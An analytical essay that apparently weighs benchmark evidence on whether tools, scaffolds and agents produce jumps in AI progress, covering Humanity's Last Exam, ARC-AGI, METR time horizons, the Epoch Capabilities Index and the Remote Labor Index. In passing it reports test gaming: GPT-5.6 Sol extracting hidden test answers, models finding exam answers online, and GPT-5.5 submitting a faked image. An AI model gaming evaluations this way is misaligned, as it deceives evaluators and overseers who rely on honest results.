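The 2025 figures are from OpenAI's launch announcement for o3 and o4-mini. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a page of notes on Mythos Preview, gives that model's scores, and a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* gives those for Mythos 5. CodingFleet compares Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. The DeepSeek scores are from LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*, and the Opus 4.7 scores are from a list by AI Stats and from *Humanity's Last Exam* on There's AI For That.

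On the AIME, a Python interpreter eliminated more than 90% of the mistakes o4-mini made without one, as one would expect on a test where many problems can be solved by calculation. On Humanity's Last Exam, tools usually multiplied the odds of a correct answer by only 1.3 to 1.5. This multiplier hardly changed between o3 and Mythos 5, although scores without tools nearly tripled.

Mythos Preview could search the web, read pages and run code, but it could also use up to three million tokens, with a summary of its work every 50,000, so some of the gap may come from working for longer. A model with a browser might also find the exam's answers online. Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the questions and had another model look for cheating in the transcripts. For Opus 4.6, an improved check found three more cases, and Anthropic (2026) lowered the score with tools from 53.1% to 53.0%. Cheating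 that the checks can detect therefore explains very little of the gap.

Scores for the same model also vary between testers. Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 scored 59.0% without tools, but CodingFleet lists Fable 5 at 56.8%, and Artificial Analysis (2026) measured it at 53%, with 9% of tasks refused or switched to another model. These scores span about 6 percentage points, which is about as large as the gain from tools.

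Scores both with and without tools are often harder to find for newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists only results with tools on Humanity's Last Exam: 57.2% for Astra, 65.0% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 63.6% for Claude Opus 5. FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, normally allows models to run Python, so it has no separate scores for models without tools. Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest tier, which doesn't show how much Python contributed and leaves almost no room to measure a further gain.

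### How many months the tools are worth

The gaps can be turned into months by asking how fast scores without tools were rising. OpenAI's o3 scored 20.3% in mid-April 2025 and Mythos 5 scored 59.0% about 13.8 months later:

(59.0 − 20.3) / 13.8 = 2.8 points a month

At that pace of 2.8 points a month, the 5.5 points that tools added for Mythos 5 equal 2.0 months of progress. GPT-5.5's gain of 10.8 points equals 3.9 months, and DeepSeek's gain of 17.3 points equals 6.2 months.

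The results depend somewhat on the period chosen. From Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026 to Mythos 5 in June, the score rose 14.6 points in 3.6 months, or 4.1 points a month. At that rate, the three gains equal 1.3, 2.6 and 4.2 months of progress. With either period, the gains are far below the ten years that AI Impacts used as its lowest threshold for a discontinuity.

This method stops working once scores level off. The best score with tools was 64.7% in April 2026, and Fable 5.1 raised it only to 65.0% in September. At that pace, a gain of 5.5 points would equal about seven years of progress. More likely, the remaining questions are unusually hard or have disputed answers, which would also explain why tools added less for Mythos 5 than for Mythos Preview.

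DeepSeek's model gained the most from tools, but it didn't advance the frontier. With tools, it scored higher than Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 had without them, but still nearly five points lower than Mythos Preview had scored with tools in April.

### Simple and elaborate scaffolds

Building a more sophisticated program, or scaffold, around a model that already has tools is a different change from giving a model tools in the first place. METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do, studied the effect of different scaffolds while keeping the model fixed (METR, 2024). The simplest scaffold let GPT-4 run commands and Python code, one action at a time. The most elaborate added a web browser, better file editing and other tools. It also generated eight possible actions at each step and chose among them with a second model, trained on nearly 9,000 human ratings.

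METR tested GPT-4 on 195 tasks, from repairing a server to answering difficult questions. The June 2023 version succeeded 30% of the time with the simplest scaffold and 38% with the most elaborate, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. OpenAI's training made a much larger difference, raising the success rate with the simplest scaffold from 5% for the raw model, which hadn't been trained to follow instructions, to 30% for the June version. METR spent only a day or two adapting the scaffold to the raw model, so the true gain from training is probably somewhat smaller than 25 points.

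AutoGPT, the scaffold that caused so much excitement in spring 2023, did noticeably worse than METR's simplest program. So did a version of ReAct, another popular design, in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. AutoGPT had executive control and a memory, the kinds of parts that people had expected to make each other more useful.

Commercial scaffolds are much better now than they were then. METR (2026) compared two of them, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex (now the name of a coding agent), with its own general-purpose scaffolds. It used the time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines as how long humans take to do the tasks that a model completes with a given probability.

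Claude Opus 4.5 did about equally well in Claude Code and in a very simple ReAct loop. When METR repeatedly drew random samples from the results, Claude Code did better in 50.7% of them. GPT-5 did better with Codex than with METR's more complicated scaffold in only 14.5% of samples, but that difference isn't statistically significant either. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget barely changed its result.

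The transcripts show how extra structure can hurt performance. In one run, Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, found at step four that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. In other runs, it used most of its limited queries in a script that didn't print the answers. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering further help to a user who didn't exist. People normally use these products interactively and can correct such mistakes, so METR's test may underrate the products.

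Gundlach, Brown and colleagues reached a very different conclusion after analysing 18 models on a public leaderboard that runs agents with more than one scaffold. In the most extreme cases, changing the scaffold made the same accuracy about 100 times cheaper. They estimate that AI progress cuts the price of a given level of performance about tenfold a year, so a 100-fold drop equals roughly two years of progress. After controlling for price and test, differences between scaffolds explained more of the variation in scores than differences between models did.

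These findings don't really contradict METR's. A hundredfold saving is a reduction in cost, while METR mainly compared how much agents could do with a generous budget. The baseline, the leaderboard's general scaffold, also makes the model write Python for every action, even a web search, which may suit some tasks poorly. All 18 models were leading models of their time, so they probably differed less from one another than the scaffolds did.

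Gundlach and colleagues also found that the right scaffold depends on the model. On GAIA, a test of research tasks for AI assistants, switching from the general scaffold to a specialised one helped some models and hurt others. This is an interaction in the sense of the earlier formula, and its sign varies from model to model. Matching a model with the right scaffold might therefore produce a system jump. On a set of scientific programming tasks, however, a scaffold that let the model debug its own work improved every model's results and lowered the cost of running it.

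### Searching for programs on ARC-AGI

The ARC-AGI tests are supposed to measure how well a system handles unfamiliar problems. In the first two, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rule can be written as a short program, and a computer can check whether the program reproduces the examples, so language models and code should work together especially well on these puzzles.

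In 2024 the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write thousands of Python programs for each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, revise the promising ones and choose from those that fitted the puzzle's examples. This method scored about 43%, compared with about 5% when GPT-4o answered directly. It multiplied the odds of solving a puzzle by about 14, much more than tools do on Humanity's Last Exam. But by the end of that year, an early version of OpenAI's o3 had scored 76% by reasoning in words, without running any programs.

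The sequence was even faster on ARC-AGI-2. In December 2025 the start-up Poetiq reached 54% with a scaffold that had Gemini 3 Pro write solutions, test them and revise them, 23 points more than the 31% the model scored by itself. This was the best result at the time, so it was a frontier gain of a decent size. It cost about $31 a puzzle, compared with 81 cents for the model alone. About a week later, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched the result without Poetiq's scaffold, so the scaffold had added about as much as a few weeks of progress in models.

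OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2, which leaves little room for improvement on either test.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games with no instructions, in which the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. Here the way of connecting the parts made a spectacular difference. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two scaffolds around the same model. In the standard one, Astra can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other, called the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. These are some of the scores at different settings for how much the model reasons:

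| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

At maximum effort, keeping the reasoning raised the score by 36 points and multiplied the odds of success by about 42. It also cut the cost of the test from $26,098 to $17,332, since Astra didn't have to work out the same things repeatedly. This is probably the fixed-model result closest to what the argument for jumps predicts, because a fairly small change to how a memory connects to a reasoner turned a mediocre result into a nearly perfect one.

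Part of the gain came from the better model. Even with the standard scaffold, Astra about doubled the best earlier score. Vellum, a company that makes software for building AI applications, lists earlier scores of 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model. OpenAI's launch table compares Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to scores that other models seem to have achieved without it, which makes Astra look further ahead than it was.

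Whether the new model and the new scaffold helped each other depends on a score that ARC Prize doesn't give, which is how Sol would do with the adapter. Call it x. The interaction in percentage points is:

I = 98.6 − 62.7 − x + 7.8 = 43.7 − x

The two improvements reinforced each other if Sol would have scored less than about 44% with the adapter, or less than 78% on the log-odds scale. Sol might have scored low because it couldn't use its old reasoning well, or high because the standard scaffold had been holding back every model that relies on hidden reasoning.

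It is also debatable whether the adapter joined a new part to Astra. The hidden reasoning was the model's own, and the standard scaffold discarded it between moves, so the adapter may mostly have removed an obstacle. ARC Prize keeps the standard scaffold so that every company's models are treated alike, and because it thinks a general AI should be able to cope with it.

ARC Prize tested Astra in a third scaffold, PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. In one game, a maze with guards, Astra first wrote a program for finding routes, then added one for combat, one for predicting the guards' patrols, and one for comparing its predictions with what happened. A single model built its own symbolic components as it needed them. But Astra had already solved practically everything without running code, so these programs could hardly have raised its score.

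### Taking memory, planning and self-checking away

*Voyager* (2023) describes an agent of the same name that uses GPT-4 to play Minecraft. Its designers tested it without its main parts, which include an automatic curriculum, a skill library and a self-checking step. The curriculum proposes the next task based on what the agent has and can do. The skill library stores programs that worked, so the agent can reuse them later, for example to make another pickaxe. In the self-checking step, GPT-4 judges whether a task is complete and, if not, suggests what went wrong.

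The researchers counted how many different items the agent discovered. The count fell by 93% when they replaced the curriculum with random tasks, and by 73% when they removed self-checking. Without the skill library, the agent did well at first and then levelled off, because the harder items depended on earlier skills. The choice of model mattered just as much. The agent discovered 5.7 times as many items when GPT-4 wrote the programs as when GPT-3.5 did.

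These losses are as large as the argument for jumps requires. If each part triples performance, removing one should reduce performance by two-thirds, and removing either of two of Voyager's parts reduced it by more. Part of the reason is that each stage of Minecraft depends on the one before. A player needs wood to make a wooden pickaxe, then uses it to mine stone for a better pickaxe, which can mine iron. An agent that fails at one stage never reaches the later items, so even a modest fall in reliability can greatly reduce the number of items it obtains. A random task list is also worse than having no plan, because it may list diamonds before the agent has a pickaxe. And since the tests removed parts one at a time, they don't measure how the parts interact.

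A newer Minecraft agent, *Odyssey* (2024), uses a much smaller language model with eight billion weights and starts with a library of ready-made skills. Tests that removed the planner and the library separately showed that both were essential for exploring. Without the library, the small model was mostly unable to write programs that ran. GPT-4 could write its own skills in Voyager, so Voyager needed a library less in the early stages. The two agents aren't directly comparable, but together they suggest that stored skills partly substitute for a better model.

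### Gains that fade and gains that grow

If a scaffold only makes up for a model's weaknesses, its value should shrink as models improve. Anthropic reports that earlier Claude models needed a complicated helper program to play Pokémon, while Claude Fable 5 finished the game using only what it saw on the screen. Program search also became less useful on the first two ARC-AGI tests as models improved. Telling a model to think step by step multiplied the value of training by about nine on some tests of older models, but by less in Davidson and colleagues' estimates for more recent ones.

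Other additions become more valuable as models improve. Anthropic let two models keep notes in files while playing the card game Slay the Spire. The notes improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as the older Opus 4.8's. If the gain for Opus 4.8 is g, the interaction between the better model and the memory is 3g − g = 2g, which is positive. This is plausibly because notes help only if the model writes down the right things and later acts on them. Davidson and colleagues likewise found that many additions began to work only when models were large enough.

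Both patterns can occur when progress is smooth. A tool might do nothing for one model, help the next a little and help the one after that a lot. A still better model might then do as well without it. AI companies now release models every few weeks, so most of these changes will look gradual, but someone who skipped several models might see an apparent jump.

Using more agents can also help. According to the summary of Anthropic's *System Card*, Mythos 5 found 88.0% of the answers on BrowseComp, a test of searching for obscure facts online, and 93.3% when several copies worked as a team. The team missed just over half as many answers as the single copy. The parts that worked together were all neural networks, as in the self-checking scaffold for Olympiad proofs.

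### Models trained to use their tools

All these comparisons may exaggerate what tools contribute, because companies now train their models with tools. A model trained for months with a code interpreter may have learned to rely on it, and would then score lower without it than a model trained equally hard to work alone.

Gundlach and colleagues give some reason to take this seriously. Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on a test of reproducing published research, and Anthropic can train the model and adjust the scaffold to suit each other. They say they can't establish from their data that this is the cause. METR's results count somewhat against it, since Opus 4.5 did equally well in a plain loop that nobody had tuned for it. That loop still gave the model tools, so METR's comparison is only about fitting a model to one particular scaffold.

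The objection may also help explain why DeepSeek's model gained so much more from tools than GPT-5.5 did. Without tools, they scored nearly the same on Humanity's Last Exam, with 42.7% for DeepSeek's model and 41.4% for GPT-5.5. Tools added 17.3 points to the DeepSeek model's score and 10.8 to GPT-5.5's. DeepSeek may have trained its model more heavily on searching, or given it better tools or more time.

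Schick and colleagues tested their trained model, Toolformer, both with its tools and with them switched off. On one set of arithmetic word problems, the underlying model scored 9.6% after extra training on ordinary text. The version trained on the same text with tool calls added scored 14.8% with tools switched off and 40.4% with them on. Training with tool calls had therefore made the model slightly better even without tools. General models also earned gold-medal scores at the 2025 Olympiad without tools, which suggests that modern training leaves a model quite capable by itself.

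Toolformer was a small model trained briefly, so its results aren't conclusive for the models of 2026. A proper test would train two copies of a current model, one with tools and one without, then score each with and without them. If the copy trained without tools scored higher without them than the other copy did, the difference would show how much the usual comparison exaggerates the benefit of tools. Training a leading model twice is very expensive, which is probably why the published scores come from one copy.

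## Whether progress trends bend when tools and agents arrive

AI companies have been joining language models to tools, memories and other programs since 2023, and several groups have tracked the best scores over those years. If joining parts produced a large jump, it should appear in those scores. The trend also includes any gains from training models with tools, which a test that only switches the tools off can miss.

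A trend is weaker evidence than an ablation. Between 2023 and 2026, companies changed their models, training methods, scaffolds and the amount of computing they used for each answer, often in a single release. A bend in a trend shows that something changed and roughly when, but researchers then have to work out which of several closely timed changes caused it.

### AutoGPT and BabyAGI

In spring 2023, within weeks of GPT-4's release, programmers published two scaffolds that quickly became famous. AutoGPT ran GPT-4 in a loop. The user typed a goal, and the model chose an action such as a web search, read the result and chose the next action. AutoGPT also saved text from earlier steps in a database and retrieved passages that resembled the current step. BabyAGI kept a to-do list. One call to the model carried out the first task, a second wrote new tasks based on the result, and a third reordered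 the list.

Neither project trained a new neural network, so they were a fairly clean test of whether memory, control and tools would make one another more useful. Hopes for such systems were high. LessWrong's reference entry *Language model cognitive architecture* describes the language model as a "cognitive engine" and the other components as ways to fill gaps in its abilities, and it presents these systems as arguably a likely route to the first self-improving AGI.

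AutoGPT performed poorly. In METR's 2024 tests, it did worse than a bare loop with the same model. "GAIA: A Benchmark for General AI Assistants", which introduced a test of research tasks in late 2023, reported that AutoGPT with GPT-4 answered about 14% of the easiest questions and 0.4% of the middle group. GPT-4 without tools got about 9% and 3%, and GPT-4 with suitable plugins chosen by a person got about 30% and 10%. BabyAGI seems to have no comparable scores.

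The main problem was probably that GPT-4 made too many mistakes for a task with many steps. The memory was also weak because it retrieved passages that resembled the current one, which weren't necessarily the ones the agent needed.

Goertzel could reply that the loop, memory and tools were already in place, but one necessary part, a reliable enough model, was still missing. If so, agents should have improved abruptly when it arrived. Agents did begin to work later, often with loops no more elaborate than AutoGPT's. METR's measurements are the clearest evidence of how abruptly this happened.

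### METR's time horizon

To calculate the time horizon, METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they need. It then runs each AI agent on the same tasks, normally six times each, and fits a curve to the results:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^k)

Here P is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and k sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. H is the time horizon, the value of t at which the chance is exactly 50%. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that H measures task difficulty, and that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they can complete.

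Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a reference page that quotes METR's data file, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4.9 hours and an 80% horizon of 49 minutes, which implies a slope k of about 0.77. If GPT-4's curve is equally steep, its 50% horizon of 3.5 minutes implies it would finish about 16% of half-hour tasks. That low success rate would largely explain AutoGPT's poor performance.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
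|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | about 5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 17.4 hours |

The first five figures come from METR's January 2026 update and the last three from Metavert. Between the two, METR corrected a modelling mistake. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026), so the figure for GPT-5 may be slightly too high.

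GPT-4o's horizon was only about a minute and a half longer than GPT-4's, although programmers had built many scaffolds in the 14 months between them. Nine months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour. METR had given all these models tools, so access to tools can't explain the difference.

METR (2026) estimates that the horizon doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, every 131 days counting only models since 2023, and every 89 days counting only those since 2024. The 89-day figure is based on few models. The estimates also depend on which tasks are used. With METR's older set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days rather than 131. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, dates the bend to October 2024 and estimates that growth became 40% faster.

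The time horizon rose from 4.9 hours for Opus 4.5 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in 73 days, which looks like a jump. At METR's more recent estimate of one doubling every 129 days, that rise should have taken about 167 days, so Opus 4.6 was about three months ahead of the trend. Even that lead is doubtful, because the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours, and GPT-5.4, released a month later, had a horizon of 5.7 hours.

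METR can't say much about what happened next, partly because only five of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and it regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. The estimates also depend on how METR treats cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR (2026) tested in June, sometimes extracted hidden test answers instead of doing the work. Its horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those runs, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust.

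### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most tests are useful for only one to three years before the best models approach full marks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joins many tests into one scale. It gives every model an ability C, and every test a difficulty D and a steepness a, and chooses the values that best fit this equation:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. Old and new models can share a scale even if they never took the same test, as long as models in between took both tests. Epoch AI fixes the scale's units by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

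In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the highest value, 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159 to 166. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since taken the top two places. None of the six models in Hong's test, including these two, met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on its own work tasks.

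The record rose by about 6 points a year until OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini in September 2024. These were the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Since then the record has risen by about 14 points a year.

There was also a small jump at the start. On the day of that release, Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models is at 137.3 and its line for other models is at about 132.6. The gap of 4.7 points equals nearly nine months of progress at the earlier rate, far less than the ten years AI Impacts requires to count a jump as a discontinuity.

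After the jump, progress continued at a nearly constant rate. All 13 reasoning models that set a record up to June 2026 were within 2.2 points of a straight line, a gap equal to about eight weeks of progress. The Decoder reports that the lead changed hands 17 times after February 2024 and that a model typically led for about seven weeks. GPT-4, a language model from before the agents, had the longest lead on the index, at about a year.

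A point may not represent the same increase in ability everywhere on the index, though. The essay *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 needn't be the same increase in ability as going from 85 to 100. If a point near 160 represents less ability than a point near 130, progress sped up by less than the index suggests. But the time horizon, which has natural units, also bends in 2024, so the index's scale is unlikely to explain the whole speedup.

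### Matching the bends to their causes

| Period | New systems | Change in the trends |
|---|---|---|
| Spring and summer 2023 | AutoGPT, BabyAGI, ChatGPT plugins and code interpreter | No clear acceleration |
| April 2024 | No obvious candidate | ECI bends, in Epoch AI's first estimate |
| September 2024 | First reasoning models | ECI moves to a higher, steeper line |
| October 2024 | First reasoning models still new | METR's time horizon bends |
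| First half of 2025 | Coding agents Claude Code and Codex | No second bend in the ECI |

The arrival of reasoning models best matches the dates when the trends bent. Tools were available more than a year earlier, and the ECI trend did not bend again as coding agents spread.

Epoch AI's first analysis found that the index's growth rose from about 8 points a year to about 15 in April 2024, which is five months too early for this explanation. But a method that looks for a single bend may date the bend too early if the trend also jumped. Epoch AI's lines for reasoning models and other models cross in February 2024 when extended backwards. A method that makes the two lines meet would therefore put the bend in the first half of 2024, even if nothing had changed until September.

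Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data on four measures and checked how well each predicted the later data. On three of these measures, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the time horizon and a mathematics index, the best predictions overall came from using one straight line for reasoning models and another for other models. Several accelerating curves did almost as well, so the data don't firmly establish that the trend broke on a single date.

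The fourth measure, WeirdML, gives a model five attempts to submit working code but no external tools. Progress on it didn't speed up, which is what one would expect if tools had caused the acceleration elsewhere. But one would expect the same result if companies had concentrated their training on other kinds of task, which is Epoch AI's suggested explanation. WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real acceleration could easily have gone unnoticed.

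The term "reasoning model" also covers several changes, since companies used much more reinforcement learning and the models wrote far more before answering. Epoch AI reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as much as its predecessor, and that turning on extended thinking multiplied its output by another 10 to 20. Part of the gain therefore came from using more computation for each answer.

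The networks also improved at answering immediately. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the model's horizon without written reasoning at probably 15 to 40 minutes, on different tasks from METR's. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had given a median forecast that such horizons could pass seven minutes by 2028. A model that answers immediately cannot run a program or consult its notes, so this improvement must be in the network.

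All this fits a version of the missing-part story, in which tools and loops were ready in 2023 and reinforcement learning then taught models to use them. But the missing part arrived gradually. From September 2024, it took about a year and a half and a series of better models for the time horizon to rise from minutes to 12 hours. If a finished agent had suddenly appeared that month, the horizon should have jumped to many hours at once. *METR Time Horizons*, which also attributes the faster growth to reinforcement learning, predicts that growth will slow again once this training uses a sizeable share of companies' computing budgets.

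Agents may now be bending the trend indirectly, by helping to build the next models. Globaia summarises an assessment from November 2026 in which METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had about doubled. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. If the estimate is right, joining models to tools sped up research, and the gains reached users as better models.

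### Freelance work: from 2.5% to 41.3%

Agents have probably improved most dramatically on the Remote Labor Index. Its 240 projects are real commissions, including product designs, floor plans, animated advertisements and data analysis. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *AI打工大排行* (2026) that they came from 358 freelancers and took a median of 11.5 hours. Human judges compare the agent's work with the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good.

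When *Remote Labor Index* (2025) introduced the test in October 2025, the best agent completed six projects, or 2.5%. The later figures below come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, except the last three, which Anthropic published in November 2026.

| Agent or model | Date | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 (test) | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 (release) | 4.2% |
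| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 (release) | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 (release) | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 (release) | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 (results) | about 21% |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 (results) | about 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 (results) | 41.3% |

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gives Fable 5's score as 16.1%. The Center first tested it on only 218 projects because US export controls interrupted the work. Thirty-five successes out of 218 is 16.1%, and 38 out of 240 is 15.8%, so the 15.8% figure probably covers all 240 projects.

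Whether this was a jump depends on the scale. In percentage points, the record rose by about 1.8 a month from October to June and by about 5.1 a month from June to November. At the first rate, it would have reached 25% in November instead of 41.3%.

The odds of success, however, rose steeply and steadily, by a factor of about 1.3 a month in both periods. They went from about 1:39 to 1:5.3 in the first period, and then to 1:1.4 in the second. Extending that growth from June would have given a success rate of about 42% in November, almost exactly the actual result. But a single release, Fable 5, accounted for much of the first period's gain.

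Fable 5.2 was well ahead of the other two models in November. At a factor of 1.3 a month, the difference between 21% and 41.3% equals about three and a half months of progress. That is a substantial lead in a market where leaders change every few weeks, but the test is too new to compare this lead with the jumps in AI Impacts' survey.

The Center also changed the scaffold between the early tests and the ones it published in July. It ran the three new models in Claude Code or Codex, on a desktop with more than 30 professional applications, and gave them up to 24 hours for each project. It added a second agent to critique the work as a demanding client would, and the first agent kept revising until the critic approved the work or the money ran out. The Center says the critic improved results, but not by how much. It didn't publish a score for Opus 4.6 in the new scaffold, which would have shown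 how the change affected an older model.

Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 both ran in the new scaffold, so the scaffold doesn't explain why Fable 5 succeeded almost twice as often. A larger budget might explain some of the difference. The Center allowed Fable 5 $150 for each project and the others $50, because Fable 5 costs more to run and would otherwise have hit the limit too often. The Center's and Anthropic's set-ups may also differ, which makes the rise after June harder to attribute.

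The choice of judge can also affect the trend. The Center built an automatic judge and adjusted it until it matched people's verdicts on older models. The automatic judge then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, nearly three times the score people gave it. One of GPT-5.5's attractive pictures of a bathroom was a fake made with an image generator, which a judge could discover only by opening the 3D model. Switching from human judges to the automatic one would have produced a large jump in scores even if the agents had not changed.

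### Gary Marcus and the credit for coding agents

In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus gives symbolic components much more credit. He has argued for combining them with neural networks for 25 years and regards Claude Code as proof that he was right. When its source code leaked, readers found a 3,167-line file at its centre with 486 branch points, much of it ordinary if-then rules. Marcus thinks the pioneers of symbolic AI would have recognised it immediately. He says Claude Code is better "because it is neurosymbolic", not because of scaling.

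*How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* made a similar case earlier about the gains models get from running Python code. It also quotes a complaint that nearly all the money has gone to neural networks. If so, symbolic methods may have progressed slowly partly because they lacked funding.

An anonymous commenter discussing the article *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI* joked that by this standard the big AI companies had been "winning" since 2022. The joke contains a good argument. Python interpreters did not get much better between 2022 and 2026. If researchers could already connect a model to Python in 2022, the connection alone can't explain why agents had improved so much by 2026.

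METR's comparison of two testing frameworks suggests that the model mattered far more than the particular program around it. On the same tasks and in the same framework, GPT-4o had a horizon of 6 minutes and Opus 4.5 had one of 270 minutes, 45 times as long. Moving a single model from one framework to the other changed its horizon by a factor of about 1.5 at most. Both frameworks supplied tools, so the comparison doesn't show what a model could do without any. Opus 4.5 also did about as well in METR's plain loop as in Claude Code, which is evidence against the idea that Claude Code's ability comes from its thousands of lines of rules.

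A weaker version of Marcus's claim is true, which is that coding agents need their symbolic parts. An agent that can't open files or run programs is useless, however good its model is. But needing those parts doesn't show that they caused the progress.

Marcus has stronger support for his claim that scale alone wasn't enough. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 as its largest model, had no reasoning training. It scored 137.6 on the ECI, five points below o1, a reasoning model released two months earlier. o1's better training more than made up for its smaller size, but that doesn't show that if-then rules made the difference.

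His best evidence may be in how the models are trained. Epoch AI notes that progress sped up mainly in mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers. A program that tests a model's code is symbolic, and its results determine which attempts the model learns from during reinforcement learning, as Lean's did for AlphaProof.
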